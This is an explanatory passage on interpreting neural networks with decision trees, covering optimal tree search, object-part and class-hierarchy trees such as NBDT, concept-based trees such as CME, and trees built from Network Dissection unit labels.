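The usual tree-fitting program is greedy: it chooses the best question at each point without looking ahead. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two independent features, A and B, is on. A third feature, C, matches the answer 60% of the time. Neither A nor B separates the answers by itself, so the greedy program starts with C and still needs A and B afterward. A search over whole trees would find the shorter tree that uses only A and B.

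Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that several studies found such optimal trees to be a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. The search for an optimal tree becomes slow when there are many features or many possible thresholds. SPLIT, a method by Babbar and colleagues (2025), saves time by searching exactly near the top of the tree and greedily near the bottom.

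Tree Regularization would need such a search after every training step. The sepsis network trained for 300 epochs of 28 steps, or 8,400 steps. At one minute per search, the searches alone would take almost six days. It is more practical to keep the greedy program during training and run the search once, on the finished network.

Optimal search can't shorten paths below the lower limits, because those apply to every tree. Vidal and Ferry also describe decision diagrams, in which separate branches can join again. For the majority vote of 101 inputs, a diagram only has to record how many "yes" and "no" votes have been read, so it needs 51 × 51 = 2,601 questions, whereas the tree has about 4 × 10²⁹ endpoints. The diagram would fit on a computer, but nobody could follow it by hand, because an average prediction still takes 94 questions.

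### Object parts

For image networks, shorter trees aren't enough, because the questions would still be about pixels. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) instead build trees from the units of the last convolutional layer. They first add a training penalty, which needs no part labels, that pushes each unit to be active in at most one place in a picture, so that it tends to detect a single object part.

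They then calculate how much each unit contributes to the network's score for each picture. Each picture starts on its own branch, and the program repeatedly merges two branches whose pictures can share an explanation, until a few large groups remain near the top. One group might contain standing birds that the network recognises by their heads, and another flying birds that it recognises by their wings. The tree therefore sorts pictures by the parts that the network relies on, rather than by the answers to yes-or-no questions.

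One VGG-16 network told birds from other pictures with 96.5% accuracy. The tree's top level, with about five groups, reached 91.5%. But the contributions it assigned to individual units matched the real ones poorly, at 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. With about 430 groups, this rose to 0.37. The contributions were more accurate when Zhang and colleagues added them up by body part, with an average error of about 1% of the network's score.

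To name the parts, people have to look at the regions where each unit is active, or a program has to compare those regions with labelled parts in a dataset. This is much the same work as in Network Dissection.

### Groups of classes

*NBDT* (Neural-Backed Decision Tree; Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an image network with a tree. In an ordinary network, the last layer has one set of weights for each class. NBDT pairs the classes with the most similar weights, then pairs the resulting groups, and so on until a single tree contains all the classes. Each group's weights are the average of its classes' weights.

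At each branching point, the tree compares the picture's features with the weights of the two groups below and gives each group a probability. A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the first question gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. If "cat" and "dog" then get 0.5 each, both score 0.275. If "car" gets 0.9 among the vehicles, it scores 0.405, so the tree picks "car" even though "animal" had the higher probability at the first question.

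| Data | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 77.23% | 76.60% |

The tree is about as accurate as the network because it keeps nearly all of the network. Each question uses every feature from the layer below, and no one has labelled those features. The names of the groups come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A group containing cats and dogs, for example, is named "mammal". This name describes the classes in the group but not which features of the picture the network used. Wan and colleagues point out that birds can look more like planes than like cats because birds and planes both appear against the sky, so a question may depend on the background.

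User surveys gave mixed support. People saw three pictures, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to find the mistake. With the tree's explanations, leaving out the final question, 237 of 600 answers were right, compared with 87 with saliency maps. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped only a little. In another survey, people classified very blurred pictures with advice from both models. They followed the tree in 52% of the answers and the other model in 28%. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but each model was right 30% of the time.

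### Concepts in the hidden layers

A tree's questions can also be directly about concepts, such as "Is the wing red?" *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) trains a simple classifier for each concept on the network's hidden activations, then fits a shallow tree to the classifiers' outputs. Once the activations are available, this takes only a few seconds. The tree may reveal a bias if one of its questions is about something that should be irrelevant.

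For each concept, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, choose the hidden layer from which it is easiest to read. They then train a decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the network's output from the concepts. On simple drawings of shapes, fidelity was above 99% with concept labels for only 100 pictures. These tasks depended only on shape and size, which were both on the list of concepts.

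The results were much worse for 200 species of birds, with 112 concepts such as beak shape and wing colour. Fidelity was 74.4%, and accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 82.7% for the network. One reason is that errors in individual concepts add up. If two concepts are each right for 90% of pictures, both may be right for only 80%. A quarter of the test pictures had at least four wrong concepts.

The concepts describe the species well. When Kazhdan and colleagues used the correct concept labels instead of predicted ones, logistic regression identified 96.4% of the birds, and 32 concepts were almost as good as all 112. But a network trained to predict the species only through the concepts reached 75.7%. Since the original network did better, they conclude that it also uses information beyond these concepts. *Cause and Effect* (2021) likewise treats low fidelity as a sign of missing concepts. A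 concept tree can thus show that the explanation leaves out part of the network's reasoning, but it can't identify that part.

### Using unit labels as questions

Network Dissection's labels can supply the questions for such a tree. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes a system of this kind, CNN2DT, which uses the labels to make a tree that imitates an image network readable. The basic procedure would be:

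1. Dissect a late convolutional layer and keep the units that count as concept detectors.
2. For each picture, reduce each unit's activation map to its highest value.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answers from these values. A question might be "Is the snow unit's highest activation above 6?"
4. Measure fidelity on new pictures, and compare it with the fidelity of a tree that may also use the unlabelled units.
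5. Switch off a unit that the tree relies on, and check whether the network's answers change as the tree predicts.

For VGG-16, this replaces 150,528 input values with at most 512. The ski resort experiment suggests that a small tree could work for some classes, because the network could still recognise ski resorts fairly well with only 20 units of the layer. However, those units fed into thousands of weights in later layers, which a tree may not be able to imitate.

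The tree's explanations are only as accurate as its labels. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's fifth layer. If each label on a path of three questions independently had that chance of being right, all three would be right only 36% of the time. Fidelity doesn't measure whether labels are right, since renaming a unit doesn't change any of the tree's predictions.

Training with the tree penalty can also change what a unit detects, making its label wrong. One solution is to dissect the network first, keep its convolutional layers fixed, and apply the penalty only while training the later layers. The path-length estimator would then need only the later layers' weights as input, although these make up most of AlexNet's 62 million weights.

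Concept trees also need concept labels, which are hard to get outside everyday photographs. Kazhdan and colleagues used 15 labelled pictures of each bird species. With 200 species and 112 concepts, that makes 336,000 yes-or-no labels.
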